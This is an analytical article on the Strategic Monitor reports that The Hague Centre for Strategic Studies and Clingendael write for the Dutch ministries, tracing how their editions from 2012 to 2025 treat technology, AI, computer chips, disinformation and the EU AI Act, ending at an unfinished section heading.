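# Artificial intelligence and emerging technologies in the Strategic Monitor of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies

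## What the Strategic Monitor is and how an edition is made

The Strategic Monitor is a recurring report on trends in international security that The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) writes for the Dutch Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence. It belongs to the field of foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform decisions now. HCSS is a think tank in The Hague whose staff include political scientists, economists and data scientists. Willemsen (2025), in *HCSS Annual Report 2025*, counts over a hundred publications for that year and five research programmes, one of them on economics and technology. In some years HCSS has written the Monitor together with the Clingendael Institute, a think tank and academy for international affairs. (HCSS also writes a Strategic Monitor for the Dutch police, which is a different publication.)

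The ministries commission the Monitor through PROGRESS, their joint programme of research to support policy. Defence minister Ollongren explained this arrangement to parliament in June 2023, after the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had questioned HCSS's transparency and a member of the lower house had asked for a list of its contracts. According to her answer, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2023), HCSS and Clingendael bid as a consortium and won an open European tender for 2017 to 2019. A second framework agreement covered 2020 to 2023. Clingendael's *Progress* page lists five work packages, and the Monitor falls under the fifth, strategic foresight.

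The answer to parliament also lists seventeen research contracts, worth about €2.7 million in total before tax, that parts of the Defence organisation gave HCSS outside PROGRESS from 2020 on. So one of the two ministries behind the Monitor is also a sizeable customer of HCSS for other work. Recent editions carry a disclaimer saying that the authors are responsible for the content and that publication does not mean the ministries agree with it. The disclaimer does not rule out the ministries' involvement in making the Monitor, and they were involved in making the 2023 edition.

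### Editions since 2012

Until 2017, HCSS and Clingendael each wrote its own Monitor. In June 2015 HCSS described the Strategic Monitor as one annual publication consisting of two reports. Clingendael's reports began with *Continuïteit en onzekerheid in een veranderende wereld* in March 2012 and ended with *Multi-Orde* in February 2017. After the consortium won the PROGRESS tender, the institutes merged their annual reports and published jointly from the 2017–2018 edition to the 2023 edition.

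The table combines HCSS's own list of annual reports with the overview of earlier editions in *Barsten en Blokken* (Bekkers, Aartsma and Sweijs, 2024). Neither list is complete. *Hanging Together*, for example, appears in neither, and its entry in the table comes from Clingendael's *Strategic Monitor 2021-2022* page.

| HCSS edition | Date | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| *Lichten in de Duisternis* (Lights in the Darkness) | February 2012 | HCSS |
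| *De Toekomst in Alle Staten* (The Future in All States) | March 2013 | HCSS |
| *Four Strategic Challenges* | May 2014 | HCSS |
| *The Return of Ghosts Hoped Past?* | June 2015 | HCSS |
| *The Wheel of Fortune* | June 2016 | HCSS |
| *Volatility and Friction in the Age of Disintermediation* | February 2017 | HCSS |
| *Stilte voor de Storm?* (Calm before the Storm?) | February 2018 | HCSS and Clingendael |
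| *Interregnum* | December 2018 | HCSS and Clingendael |
| *The Writing on the Wall* | January 2020 | HCSS and Clingendael |
| *Geopolitical Genesis* | March 2021 | HCSS and Clingendael |
| *Hanging Together* | 2021–2022 edition | HCSS and Clingendael |
| *Barsten en Blokken* (Cracks and Blocs) | January 2024 | HCSS and Clingendael |
| *Chaos, Orde en Machtspolitiek* (Chaos, Order and Power Politics) | December 2024 | HCSS |

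The year in an edition's name may differ from the year it was published. The "2023" edition came out in January 2024 and the "2025" edition in December 2024.

For 2025 there were two Monitors again. *Chaos, Orde en Machtspolitiek* (Bekkers, de Wijk and colleagues, 2024) presents them as complementary, with Clingendael concentrating on important international actors and exploring scenarios, and HCSS working by theme and reasoning forward from recent history. This difference does not explain why the joint series stopped. The framework agreement for 2020 to 2023 had run out by then, which may be part of the reason, although both institutes went on working under PROGRESS.

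Clingendael's Monitor for 2025–2030, *Geopolitiek changement op het wereldtoneel* (Aartsma, Klein and Schrader, 2025), followed in January 2025. A year later the institute renamed its annual foresight study the Geostrategic Perspective. The 2026 edition, *Middenmacht en Onmacht op een veranderend Wereldtoneel* (Aartsma, Verbossen and colleagues, 2026), sketches eight scenarios for middle powers up to 2040. The two uncertainties behind the scenarios are whether middle powers cooperate and whether the world order becomes multipolar or bipolar. Technology is one of seven background trends.

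HCSS may have dropped the old name too. Its website menu used to list "PROGRESS / Strategic Monitor", but by November 2026 the entry read "PROGRESS / Trends & Forecast", as seen on the HCSS vacancy page *Strategisch Analist (Medior)* (2026). The 2025 edition is the latest known HCSS Monitor for the ministries.

### Alerts and background studies

Clingendael lists the annual report alongside Monthly Alerts, Strategic Alerts, scenario studies and trend reports. Monthly Alerts gave short summaries of recent developments, each with a reading list. Strategic Alerts responded to an incident or crisis, or were written in advance to coincide with an important event.

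An HCSS alert about March 2017 covers subjects ranging from the Dutch quarrel with Turkey and the French presidential election to the war in Syria, with entries towards the end on biotechnology as a weapon, 3D printing of missiles and bots in election campaigns. It also has a monthly forecast of where political violence might break out, which HCSS computed from yearly structural data and automated counts of reported events. That month the forecast listed Bangladesh, Nepal and Cambodia. New technology is easy to include in this format because an entry needs only a paragraph and a few links, but an entry can also be written with little analysis. The one on 3D printing warns that rogue states could use printers to build missiles and recommends two articles, but doesn't estimate how likely this is or when it might happen.

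PROGRESS also pays for longer studies of single subjects. Under strategic foresight for 2022, the minister's answer to parliament lists a study of emerging and disruptive technologies, along with others on critical raw materials and future military interventions. So HCSS and the ministries did not necessarily ignore a technology that gets little coverage in an annual report.

### How the 2023 edition came about

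The 2023 edition is meant to look about five years ahead, using roughly ten years of data. Its methods appendix describes four phases of work between January and December 2023.

The researchers began with longlists of threats, opportunities and key actors in five domains: peace and security; political and social stability and migration; environment, climate and natural resources; economy and trade; and technology. They filled the lists from academic literature, other foresight studies, earlier work by the two institutes, trend data and interviews with about twenty people. The introduction to the edition describes the interviewees as experts on Dutch foreign and security policy, while the appendix specifies that they were stakeholders from the two commissioning ministries.

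Then the team had to get from long lists to a few themes, and it used four methods side by side.

- An expert survey went to at least a hundred specialists from universities, think tanks, government, business and civil society. It showed them some twenty threatening trends, twenty hopeful ones and twenty actors, and asked which mattered most.
- A representative sample of the Dutch population got the same questions.
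- A data analysis measured how the main trends and actors had developed over ten years. Some indicators captured the actual state of affairs and others how people perceived it.
- Two focus groups of young people discussed the provisional results. The authors wanted them because the young live close to technological change and expert surveys often under-represent them.

The project team clustered related items into four themes, discussed these with the ministry interviewees in a workshop, and then revised its first outline. The appendix does not give the weight of each of the four methods, so the selection at this stage rests on the team's judgement. The themes were armed conflict and war, economy and prosperity, sovereignty and foreign influence, and climate and security. Technology, one of the five initial domains, did not become a theme.

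Each theme got its own study, built around three research questions. What are the main threats and opportunities for Dutch and European security interests? How are the relevant international norms and rules developing? Which actors can the Netherlands and Europe work with? Bekkers and colleagues define norms as informal expectations about how states should behave and rules as binding treaty obligations, so a government can profess a norm and still break the matching rule. They class actors as supportive, opposing or "complicated". On the affordability of the energy transition, for example, they class Japan and Chile as supportive, Russia and China as opposing, and Saudi Arabia as complicated. Every study ends with possible developments over the next five years.

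In the last phase, a writing team from both institutes combined the four studies into a single account of the world's future. Colleagues at both institutes reviewed the draft, the ministries commented on it, and the team worked the comments into the final text.

Officials therefore had a say at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. This is sensible enough for a report meant to be useful to policymakers, but it probably also makes the Monitor less likely to contain something the ministries had not thought of. The surveys and focus groups are the main counterweight to this.

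### The 2025 edition: propositions and scores

The 2025 edition is organised differently. Bekkers and colleagues wrote eleven propositions about global dynamics in the coming years and grouped them under four themes: war in Europe, economy and power, balance-of-power politics and polarisation, and value systems and narratives. They describe the propositions as a selection that illustrates the main trends but does not cover them all.

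Each proposition comes with a short assessment and a table of indicators, the measurable signs that a threat is rising, falling or steady. Each indicator is scored as up, down or unchanged for three periods: the past ten years, the past two, and the coming two to five. The authors phrase each indicator so that "up" always means more threat or risk for the Netherlands and Europe. The score for the future is their own estimate.

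Take the proposition that Russian hybrid conflict in the Netherlands and Europe is growing in scale and severity. Hybrid conflict is the coordinated use of means such as sabotage, cyberattack and disinformation below the threshold of open war. HCSS splits it into two composite indicators:

- *Physical:* arson and explosions, murder and attempted murder, organised violence, and disruption or sabotage of infrastructure.
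- *Non-physical:* political subversion, cyber operations, disinformation, espionage, malign finance and economic coercion.

To score them, HCSS collected 274 incidents from open sources, all certainly or probably Russian, in the EU member states, Norway and the United Kingdom between 2014 and 4 December 2024. The total shows no clear rise over the decade, and HCSS attributes a dip in 2019 and 2020 to the Covid pandemic. Physical incidents, however, rose steeply in the last two years, especially in 2024, led by arson and explosions. In July 2024, for example, a firebomb in a parcel went off in a distribution centre at Leipzig airport. According to Germany's domestic intelligence service, it would have exploded in the air if the flight had not been delayed.

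HCSS therefore scored the non-physical indicator as unchanged over both the ten-year and two-year periods. It concluded from the physical incidents that Russia seemed to have adopted a new tactic of disrupting Europe by attacking people and property. It thought these attacks would probably intensify further for as long as the war in Ukraine and Western involvement in it continued.

Splitting the indicator was a good decision, since the total alone would have shown nothing. But the data are sparse, with about 25 incidents a year across ten types and about thirty countries. HCSS says it has probably recorded a limited part of the real number, and quotes the Czech foreign minister, who spoke of 500 suspicious incidents in Europe in 2024 alone, up to 100 of them attributable to Russia. A count from open sources also rises when journalists and security services look harder, so part of the jump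 in 2024 could be due to better reporting.

### Fast-moving technology in the two formats

A technology that changes within months and turns up in every theme is awkward for both designs, though not for the same reasons.

The 2023 method guaranteed technology a place on the longlists but not beyond them. The team wanted themes that were well spread over the five domains, and technology could be included only as part of a theme, for instance as a means of foreign interference. There is a case for this approach, because armies, companies and propagandists all use technology, and readers who care about war, trade or politics will look for its harms under those subjects. But the three research questions are then never applied to technology itself, and no chapter brings together who leads in it, which rules govern it and how fast it is moving.

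The other difficulty is time, because the longlists came at the start of a cycle that ran for most of 2023 and the report appeared in January 2024. More fundamentally, the method relies on continuity. Bekkers and colleagues argue that national interests hardly change, that abrupt breaks in trends are rare, and that even shocks such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine mostly speed up or slow down what was already under way. This is a reasonable view of relations between states, but it is much less safe for a technology that has no ten-year record to extrapolate from.

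The 2025 format is more flexible. It has no fixed list of domains, so it could in principle have included a proposition about any technology. Its two-year column can also show a recent change that a ten-year average would hide, as it did with sabotage.

The scores cannot show the size of a change, so a doubling and a tenfold rise get the same arrow. They also have to mark each change as good or bad for Europe. More arson is plainly bad, but whether more computing power or wider use of AI is good or bad depends on who has it and what they do with it. Scoring Europe's lag behind the United States and China avoids this problem, but it makes technology mainly a matter of economic rank.

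The incident data also don't show whether AI was involved, because HCSS sorts incidents by what they do and not by the tool used. A disinformation campaign falls in the same category whether people or a language model wrote it. If AI made such campaigns cheaper and more convincing, the number of incidents recorded might not change.

### Official use of the series

Dutch ministers have generally praised the Monitor on receiving it. In May 2014, defence minister Hennis-Plasschaert called it a crucial aid to policymaking at the defence ministry and concluded from it that there is no standard recipe for using the armed forces, according to HCSS's *Rapport* (2014). Foreign minister Bruins Slot, accepting the 2023 edition, told HCSS that now was the time to analyse trends and look ahead. Defence minister Ruben Brekelmans, who received the 2025 edition, said the monitors help the ministry prepare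 for future threats, anticipate possible scenarios and strengthen international partnerships (HCSS, 2025).

HCSS went further in June 2015, writing that the Monitor forms the basis of the cabinet's International Security Strategy. There are also signs of working contact below ministerial level. HCSS's *‘Strategisch uurtje’ bij Defensie* (2015) announces a session at the Ministry of Defence on three of that year's background reports, and its *Initiative on the Future of Transatlantic Relations* page mentions a yearly PROGRESS day that the two institutes hold with both ministries.

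This is fairly weak evidence of influence. Most of it consists of polite remarks at a presentation, which HCSS itself then published, and none of the ministers named a decision that the Monitor had changed. The 2023 edition, the most obvious look back in the series, sets out the main findings of a decade of Monitors side by side and presents them as a record of worsening security, but does not mark which expectations came true.

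## Technology and AI in the editions from 2012 to 2022

In a figure in the 2023 edition, Bekkers and colleagues look back at fourteen HCSS, Clingendael and joint reports from 2012 to 2021, giving one to four key points for each. AI is not among these points, and the only technology they name is social media, in the entry for HCSS's 2017 edition. The figure is probably a fair guide to the first five HCSS editions, but a poor one to what HCSS and Clingendael wrote about technology from 2020 on.

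### Before 2017

According to the figure, *Lichten in de Duisternis* (2012) covered how other cultures understand security and the variety of forces behind conflict. *De Toekomst in Alle Staten* (2013) dealt with the return of the state after the financial crisis. *Four Strategic Challenges* (2014) covered assertive great powers, instability around Europe, the growing role of non-state actors in conflicts, and "pivot states", smaller countries with assets that great powers want. *The Return of Ghosts Hoped Past?* (2015) covered international crises, civil wars and pandemics in Africa. *The Wheel of Fortune* (2016) contrasted worries about European security with the fact that people worldwide were on average better off. There is no mention of AI, autonomy, drones or cyberattacks in any of these entries.

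*Between Order and Chaos?* (Sweijs and Pronk, 2020) also lists what earlier editions had warned about, including great-power assertiveness, conflict over pivot states, the contagiousness of political violence and the return of crises between states in hybrid form. Technology is again absent. Both lists are short and come from the institutes themselves, so they could easily have left out a few pages on drones or hacking, but they show that technology was not a headline subject.

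The framework behind the series may explain this. The Monitor grew out of a 2010 government survey of future defence policy, which sorted possible futures along two axes: whether states or non-state actors would dominate, and whether they would mostly cooperate or clash. According to Sweijs and Pronk, the Monitor used the resulting scenarios as a constant frame of reference from 2012 to 2019. HCSS's *Volatility and Friction* (2017) still treats both axes as essential. Technology is on neither axis, so it could matter only by pushing the world along one of them, which is roughly the role HCSS gave it in 2017.

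### Disintermediation in the 2017 edition

The 2017 edition followed a year that included the Brexit vote, a failed coup in Turkey and the election of Donald Trump. It argued that this turbulence was no coincidence and that rapid technological development had greatly amplified it. It called the underlying process disintermediation, in which new technology lets people and groups deal with each other directly, without middlemen such as media companies, banks and governments.

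HCSS began by questioning the usual explanations. Other analysts blamed the decline of the West, populism or strongmen like Putin. HCSS found these explanations plausible but suspected that they came to mind too easily. Citing brain-imaging research, it argued that people imagine the future largely by recombining memories. Analysts therefore draw on the Cold War or the 1930s and may miss something that has no precedent.

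HCSS compared digital technology to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines and industrial printing presses changed society partly because people invented new ways of organising themselves around them, such as the company, the political party and modern government. HCSS called these inventions "social technologies" and expected digital technology to produce its own, which would be looser, less formal and less hierarchical. Its early example was the music industry, where faster computers and more bandwidth did not break up the old structures until millions of people were downloading through Napster and BitTorrent. HCSS saw the same change beginning in education, medicine and finance, and thought that blockchain might in time displace even Uber and Airbnb.

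Political outsiders could now appeal to voters without going through parties or newspapers. Many people also felt threatened by globalisation, and leaders responded by trying to take back control, in effect making themselves intermediaries again. HCSS cites China's Great Firewall, Russia's blocking of LinkedIn and a record number of new trade barriers. The friction in the edition's title comes largely from governments trying to close the direct connections that technology had opened.

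HCSS argues that small groups can now pose security threats that used to require a state. ISIS recruited tens of thousands of foreign fighters and raised money on a scale previously reserved for states. When HCSS presented the edition, it said that ISIS did not need CNN because it had YouTube. In October 2016 an unidentified attacker hijacked millions of internet-connected home devices and used them to cut off internet access for many people on the American east coast. HCSS also wrote that non-state actors have direct access to "weapons of mass destruction and disruption", but its examples support only the claim about disruption.

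States use the same shortcuts to bypass diplomats. HCSS cites the Russian hacking of the Democratic Party and Trump's ability to respond on Twitter when China seized an American underwater drone.

#### What the data can support

HCSS used GDELT, a large database of reported events, to support its view that the world had become more volatile. Conflictual events rose from 15% of the total in 2000 to 20% in 2016. The average score on the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most hostile events to +10 for the most cooperative, was still positive but had been falling for fifteen years. Volatility had increased significantly in the previous two years but was still far below Cold War levels.

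Farnham, De Spiegeleire and Sweijs (2017) present the hopeful side of the argument in *The Other Side of the Security Coin*, a chapter that HCSS also published separately. They report that the number of internet users per 100 people worldwide rose from about 1 in 1995 to about 44 in 2015, when it was about 80 in the European Union and 22 in sub-Saharan Africa. They describe mobile banking in Kenya and Tanzania, free online courses, and proposals for using mobile technology to report counterfeit medicines or election fraud. They argue that people who gain access to services and markets also gain a stake in stability, which makes violence less likely.

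In the same chapter of the annual report, HCSS cites Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade. The 2023 edition, by contrast, describes abrupt breaks in trends as rare. In the earlier chapter, HCSS names the internet, miniaturisation and nanotechnology as present-day accelerants, but not AI. The report's executive summary and introduction do not mention AI either, although HCSS published a separate study on AI and the future of defence in the same year as the report.

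These numbers are consistent with the thesis but don't really test it. HCSS had one series for conflict and another for internet use, but neither measures how far people bypass institutions, and two trends that rise together may be largely unrelated. The thesis also fits poorly with the finding that relations between states were getting worse while non-state actors were cooperating more with each other and clashing less. If newly empowered groups were the main source of trouble, one would expect something closer to the opposite. HCSS could reply that the technology affects relations between states through domestic politics, with angry voters making governments less cooperative. That is consistent with its account of leaders taking back control, but it needs evidence linking the technology to voters' anger. To its credit, HCSS presented disintermediation as a hypothesis and called its interpretation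 tentative.

Another problem is that the companies in this account are middlemen themselves. HCSS concedes this about Uber and Airbnb in a footnote, and adds that it might also be true of Google and Facebook. Yet it also presents Apple's and Google's platforms as a model for Dutch defence, which it says should attract outside contributors the way an app store attracts developers. The edition is at least partly describing how a few very large new intermediaries, most of them American, are replacing many old ones. If so, it matters a good deal which country the platforms are in, a worry that became more familiar in later editions.

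HCSS's policy advice was mostly about organisation. It recommended a national security council chaired by the prime minister, a government-wide capability for strategic communication, closer cooperation with companies and friendly hackers, and possibly a national cyber authority. This advice follows from the diagnosis, because a ministry of defence cannot handle the response alone if technology spreads the means of attack across society.

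The retrospective figure summarizes all this as power shifts, social media, populism and hybrid threats. The list is a fair summary of the topics but omits the claim that digital technology was the deeper cause.

### The two editions of 2018

HCSS continued to use the idea of disintermediation in its alerts for a while. In the alert about March 2017, it applied the idea to Trump's use of Twitter, through which he reached 26 million followers without the press, and warned of dangerous consequences for diplomacy elsewhere. In the entry on biotechnology, HCSS discussed Bill Gates's warning about terrorists using genetic engineering, again fearing that a small group could acquire the destructive power of a state. It judged that the threat of bioterrorism was very likely to grow over the next ten to fifteen years, and that an attack could kill more than 30 million people in less than a year.

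The figure's entry for *Stilte voor de Storm* (February 2018) lists populist movements in power, Trump in the White House, strain on the cohesion of the West, and the prospect of conflict. Technology has dropped out of the list again.

*Interregnum* (December 2018) does not appear in the figure. Sweijs and Pronk describe its theme as a transition in which the old order had died and the new one was yet to be born. HCSS released companion studies that month on military competition between states, middle powers in diplomacy and order in the European periphery. In the next edition, Sweijs and Pronk cite the study of military competition, *Threats, Arms and Conflicts*, when they link rising military research budgets to the modernisation of armed forces.

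### *The Writing on the Wall*

The January 2020 edition, *Between Order and Chaos? The Writing on the Wall*, is structured quite differently from the 2017 edition. In the web version, *Strategic Monitor 2019-2020*, Sweijs and Pronk list accelerating technological progress, shifting power and changing rules as features of a discontinuous world. But the report itself is organised around the six most urgent threats in the Dutch government's security strategy for 2018 to 2022: military threats, cyber threats, foreign interference, threats to vital economic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism. For each threat, it assesses indicators over the previous ten years and projects them to 2025.

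This changes the role of technology, which in 2017 was a driver that explained everything else. In 2020 it is mostly something to count, such as research money, cyberattacks or disinformation campaigns.

#### AI in military competition

In the chapter on military competition, Sweijs and Pronk write that states are putting considerable funds into emerging technologies such as AI and into new domains such as space. Military research budgets had stagnated between 2012 and 2014 but were growing again, which they attribute largely to the pursuit of advanced technology. China planned to modernise its armed forces fully by 2035 and was working on military uses of AI. Europe lagged behind the United States and China. In a footnote, Sweijs and Pronk explain the lag largely by disagreements among EU members over autonomous systems and over how to carry out the European Commission's AI strategy, citing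 a separate 2019 HCSS study on AI and geopolitics.

They conclude that the size of American and Chinese investments "underscores the role of AI applications in modern-day military competition". This may well be right, but the accompanying figures do not establish it, because most of them concern defence as a whole. Chinese military spending doubled from $120 billion to $240 billion between 2008 and 2018, and the EU planned a €13 billion fund for defence research and development. The only amount given specifically for military AI is France's €100 million by 2022. Readers learn that Europe is behind, but not by how much or in which areas.

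The edition's table for military competition has a single indicator for "defense R&D and procurement", which covers AI along with nuclear modernisation, satellites and conventional weapons. A surge in AI spending alone would therefore hardly show in it.

HCSS and Clingendael also used a form of AI as a research tool. They tracked threatening language between the great powers with a database that applies language-processing software to millions of newspaper articles. Threats peaked around Russia's annexation of Crimea. HCSS and Clingendael acknowledge that such databases count some events twice or put them in the wrong place, which is a reason for some caution about the 2017 event data as well.

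#### Cyberattacks, disinformation and hybrid conflict

Sweijs and Pronk offer more evidence on cyber conflict, drawing on *Conflict in Cyberspace*, a companion study from November 2019. HCSS coded a list of significant incidents kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and found seven times as many in 2018 as in 2008. The US National Security Agency said thirty states had offensive cyber capabilities. American doctrine had moved to "persistent engagement", which means continuously looking for and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses instead of waiting for an attack.

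HCSS acknowledges that these data have limits. Espionage often goes undetected, and the incident list includes economic crimes with losses above $1 million, many of which may not involve a state. The eight Western governments whose budgets HCSS examined report cyber spending so inconsistently that it could give only the direction of change, not totals.

Cyberspace is also one of the few areas where the edition is hopeful. In its assessment, new norms were emerging there, while states were increasingly fighting over the existing rules in military competition, hybrid conflict and economic security. The edition treats the growing number of governments that admit to having offensive cyber capabilities as both a sign of militarisation and a step towards the transparency that any rules would need.

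The Strategic Monitor cites the Oxford Internet Institute, which found organised disinformation campaigns in 28 countries in 2017 and in 70 in 2019. At least seven states had run campaigns abroad. The Monitor forecasts that deepfakes, which it describes as hyper-realistic fake videos that are hard to debunk, will further change the nature and impact of such campaigns. This is a forecast about AI, although it does not name AI. It is vague because it gives no date, likely user or measure of impact, so almost any later development would appear to confirm it.

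The chapter on hybrid conflict, which has a companion study, *Hybrid Conflict: Neither War nor Peace*, treats digital tools as one means among many. Sweijs and Pronk discuss the bot farms of Russia's Internet Research Agency and the cyber units of the Chinese army alongside proxy wars, economic coercion and military exercises near borders. Most Western states described their own hybrid measures as defensive, except in cyber operations, where governments were increasingly willing to declare that they would use offensive means. Britain had reserved the right to answer a cyberattack with armed force.

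#### Decoupling

The figure summarises this edition as US-China competition that spreads between economics, politics and security, with a possible decoupling of the American and Chinese economies into rival blocs. Sweijs and Pronk begin by contrasting this competition with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union traded little. The United States and China compete inside one tightly integrated economy. Mutual dependence can restrain both sides, because each has something to lose, but it can also spread a dispute from one field to another. If the two economies decoupled, that restraint would disappear, and Sweijs and Pronk expected the effect to be greatest in military competition.

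Technology has almost no part in this argument as the executive summary presents it. The summary describes rapid technological change as the setting for the shifts in the report and does not mention AI or computer chips as a reason for decoupling. It advises the Netherlands to avoid lopsided dependence on single countries and to invest in strategic autonomy "not just militarily but also economically and politically", without mentioning technological autonomy. The edition discusses AI in its account of military rivalry and decoupling in its account of economic rivalry, but its summary does not connect them.

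One part of the forecast, that some protectionism would remain in American policy, has held up. Four years after it was made, Bekkers and colleagues found that protectionism had continued under President Biden, with the Inflation Reduction Act as the main example. The claim that decoupling would remove restraints on military competition is harder to judge, since the two economies had not fully separated by then. In 2020, decoupling was expected to worsen military competition, whereas according to the 2023 edition, a war over Taiwan might cause an abrupt decoupling. Both could be true, but they call for different policies. Europe should be wary of cutting trade if trade prevents war, but should reduce its dependence beforehand if war is going to cut trade anyway.

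### *Geopolitical Genesis* and *Hanging Together*

*Geopolitical Genesis* (Thompson, Pronk and van Manen, 2021), the 2021 edition, shifted the focus to Europe and examined Dutch foreign and security policy after the Covid pandemic. According to Diplomat Magazine (2021), the report describes six major challenges for the next ten years and urges Europe to act more assertively as a "nascent world power". The figure's entry for this edition lists Europe's geopolitical awakening and a trade war between the United States and China. Neither summary mentions technology.

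Technology became much more prominent in *Hanging Together*, the 2021–2022 edition. Clingendael lists five supporting studies, two of them about technology. *Taming Techno-Nationalism* offers a policy agenda on techno-nationalism, the tendency of governments to treat technology as a matter of national power. *Shifting Sands of Strategic Stability* deals with emerging technologies and arms control. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. The edition's overall aim is to identify policies and partners that would give the Netherlands and the EU more strategic autonomy.

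Neither *Hanging Together* nor *Interregnum* appears in the retrospective figure. Bekkers and colleagues therefore left out the edition with the most visible work on technology, and they also left military AI out of the entry for 2020. AI is absent from the figure partly because of these choices, made in 2023, and partly because of what the institutes had written before.

### From empowerment to rivalry

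Between 2017 and 2022, the emphasis of these editions moved from technology that empowers individuals and small groups to technology that great powers compete over. The typical users of new technology are an ISIS recruiter and a Kenyan with a mobile bank account in the 2017 edition, and the Chinese army and US Cyber Command three years later. The tone also changed. Farnham and colleagues had expected internet access to strengthen societies, but Sweijs and Pronk observed that greater connectivity had not necessarily brought people closer together.

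There is little sign that technology had a prominent role before 2017, so the change was not a steady trend over the decade. The two views also overlap, since Russian hackers already appear in the 2017 edition and one of the ten studies for 2020 is called *Terrorism in the Age of Technology*. In 2020, Sweijs and Pronk treat AI as a weapon that states buy to gain an advantage over each other, not quite as a prize in itself. The idea that states compete for technological leadership itself fits the 2022 study of techno-nationalism better.

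A simpler explanation is that HCSS gave technology whatever role suited the main story of the year. After the Brexit vote and Trump's election, HCSS was writing about upheaval from below, and it described technology as empowering outsiders. Once the rivalry between the United States and China had become the main subject, it wrote about technology in terms of military budgets and Europe's lag. In the 2019 study that Sweijs and Pronk cite on that lag, HCSS did start from AI and ask how it would affect geopolitics, but that study was not one of the ten written for the Monitor.

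## AI in the 2023 and 2025 editions

*Barsten en Blokken*, the 2023 edition, describes a world splitting into a Western bloc, a bloc led by China and a large group of countries that refuse to choose between them. Technology is not one of its four themes, so Bekkers and colleagues discuss AI only in connection with other topics, mainly Europe's economic weakness, EU regulation and foreign interference. They do not mention chatbots or language models in the main report, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, shortly before work on the edition began.

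### Technological lead and computer chips

Bekkers and colleagues regard a technological lead as a crucial source of power. They cite the French think tank Institut Montaigne, which wrote that American leaders know their dominance owes as much to technology as to their twelve aircraft carriers, and that Europe is absent from this battlefield. Computing, once one industry among others, is now the basis for technologies used across the economy, such as AI, biotechnology, new materials and cloud services. Europe trails the United States and China on most of the measures Bekkers and colleagues list, including research spending, the number of start-ups and the number of technology companies in the world's top hundred.

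The main report has little more on AI as a source of power. These measures describe the whole digital economy, and Bekkers and colleagues give no figures for them.

The edition's appendix on the economy is more specific because it discusses computer chips at length, and advanced chips make AI and quantum computing possible. Bekkers and colleagues compared ten years of strategy documents and leaders' speeches from China, the United States and the EU, then examined what each had actually done. Chinese leaders began to stress self-reliance and technological leadership around 2010. American national security strategies did so from 2017, and the EU's annual State of the Union speeches from 2022.

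The EU hoped that its Chips Act would mobilise more than €43 billion in public and private investment, but only €3.3 billion was to come from the EU, and part of the money was already meant for chips under other programmes. Germany alone had promised about €10 billion to Intel and €5 billion to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for factories there.

Governments were also trying to keep chip technology from each other. The United States had banned exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China had begun to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The Dutch government had extended its export restrictions on ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, to the company's second most advanced generation of machines.

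The appendices score trends in the same way as the 2025 edition, with arrows for the past ten years and an estimate for the next five. These are the indicators that come closest to technology:

| Appendix | Indicator | Past ten years | Next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Perceived need to keep a technological lead or overcome weaknesses | Up | Steady or up |
| Economy | Measures to promote local chip production | Up | Up |
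| Economy | Measures to protect local chip production | Up | Up |
| Interference | Technological and cyber capabilities of hostile actors | Up | Up |
| Interference | Information and disinformation campaigns | Up | Up |
| Armed conflict | No technology indicator | – | – |

Bekkers and colleagues rate the growing wish to restrict trade as bad for the Netherlands, which depends on open markets. They rate the chip measures themselves as neutral, partly because Europe is taking them too. The distinction is sensible, but nearly every arrow points up, so the scores do little to help policymakers decide what matters most.

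The appendix concludes that the contest is ultimately about winning the "fourth industrial revolution", and that the winner will set the rules for the world. This doesn't follow from the evidence on chips. The Netherlands makes machines that China wants, Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, and China controls important raw materials. Several countries can therefore obstruct the others, which is different from a race with one winner. Europe also has some part in the contest, through the Netherlands.

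Bekkers and colleagues see an opportunity for public investment in technology with both civilian and military uses. They point to the precedent of the Cold War, when the search for precision weapons produced ever more powerful chips and so helped start the information technology revolution. They think Europe is still at an early stage of this kind of cooperation, and propose large pan-European defence companies that could draw in civilian innovation through open supply chains.

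### The judgement on the AI Act

EU rules often spread beyond the EU because its market is so large, an effect known as the Brussels effect. Bekkers and colleagues cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as a success. Technology companies found it cost-effective to comply with it worldwide, and other governments adopted it to make trade with the EU easier. Bekkers and colleagues doubt that newer digital laws will do as well. Europe is behind the United States and China in computing and even further behind in AI, and countries with a lead can dictate international rules. The AI Act, then about to become law, therefore risked becoming largely irrelevant.

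This argument has a gap, because Europe was already behind in computing when the GDPR spread, so a lag alone is not enough to stop a European rule from spreading abroad. Companies complied because they wanted access to the market and did not want to run two versions of a product, and neither reason depends on who invented the technology. A foreign lead in AI could still matter if European customers have no good alternative, because a foreign company can then hold a product back from Europe or press for looser rules with some hope of success.

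Bekkers and colleagues also consider whether the EU should use its regulatory power as a geopolitical weapon. It could make access to its market conditional or try to persuade others with an attractive model, for instance on the ethics of AI. They cite the Brussels think tank CEPS, which warned that regulating for geopolitical ends would damage the EU's reputation as a principled actor. They seem to think the EU should reserve such steps for specific cases of coercion by others.

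Almost three years later, the judgement looks too strong, though not baseless. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025. But the duties for high-risk AI systems, the core of the law, have not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply this month.

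The AI Act remains relevant inside the EU, which is still adding bans to it. Bekkers and colleagues were mainly concerned with its influence abroad, however, and the delay gives some support to their doubts, since companies have little reason to adopt a standard worldwide before it binds them in Europe. But the EU postponed the duties itself, and no American or Chinese rulebook has replaced the Act. It will probably not be clear whether the Act has a Brussels effect until its main duties have applied for a few years.

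### Interference and the election scenario

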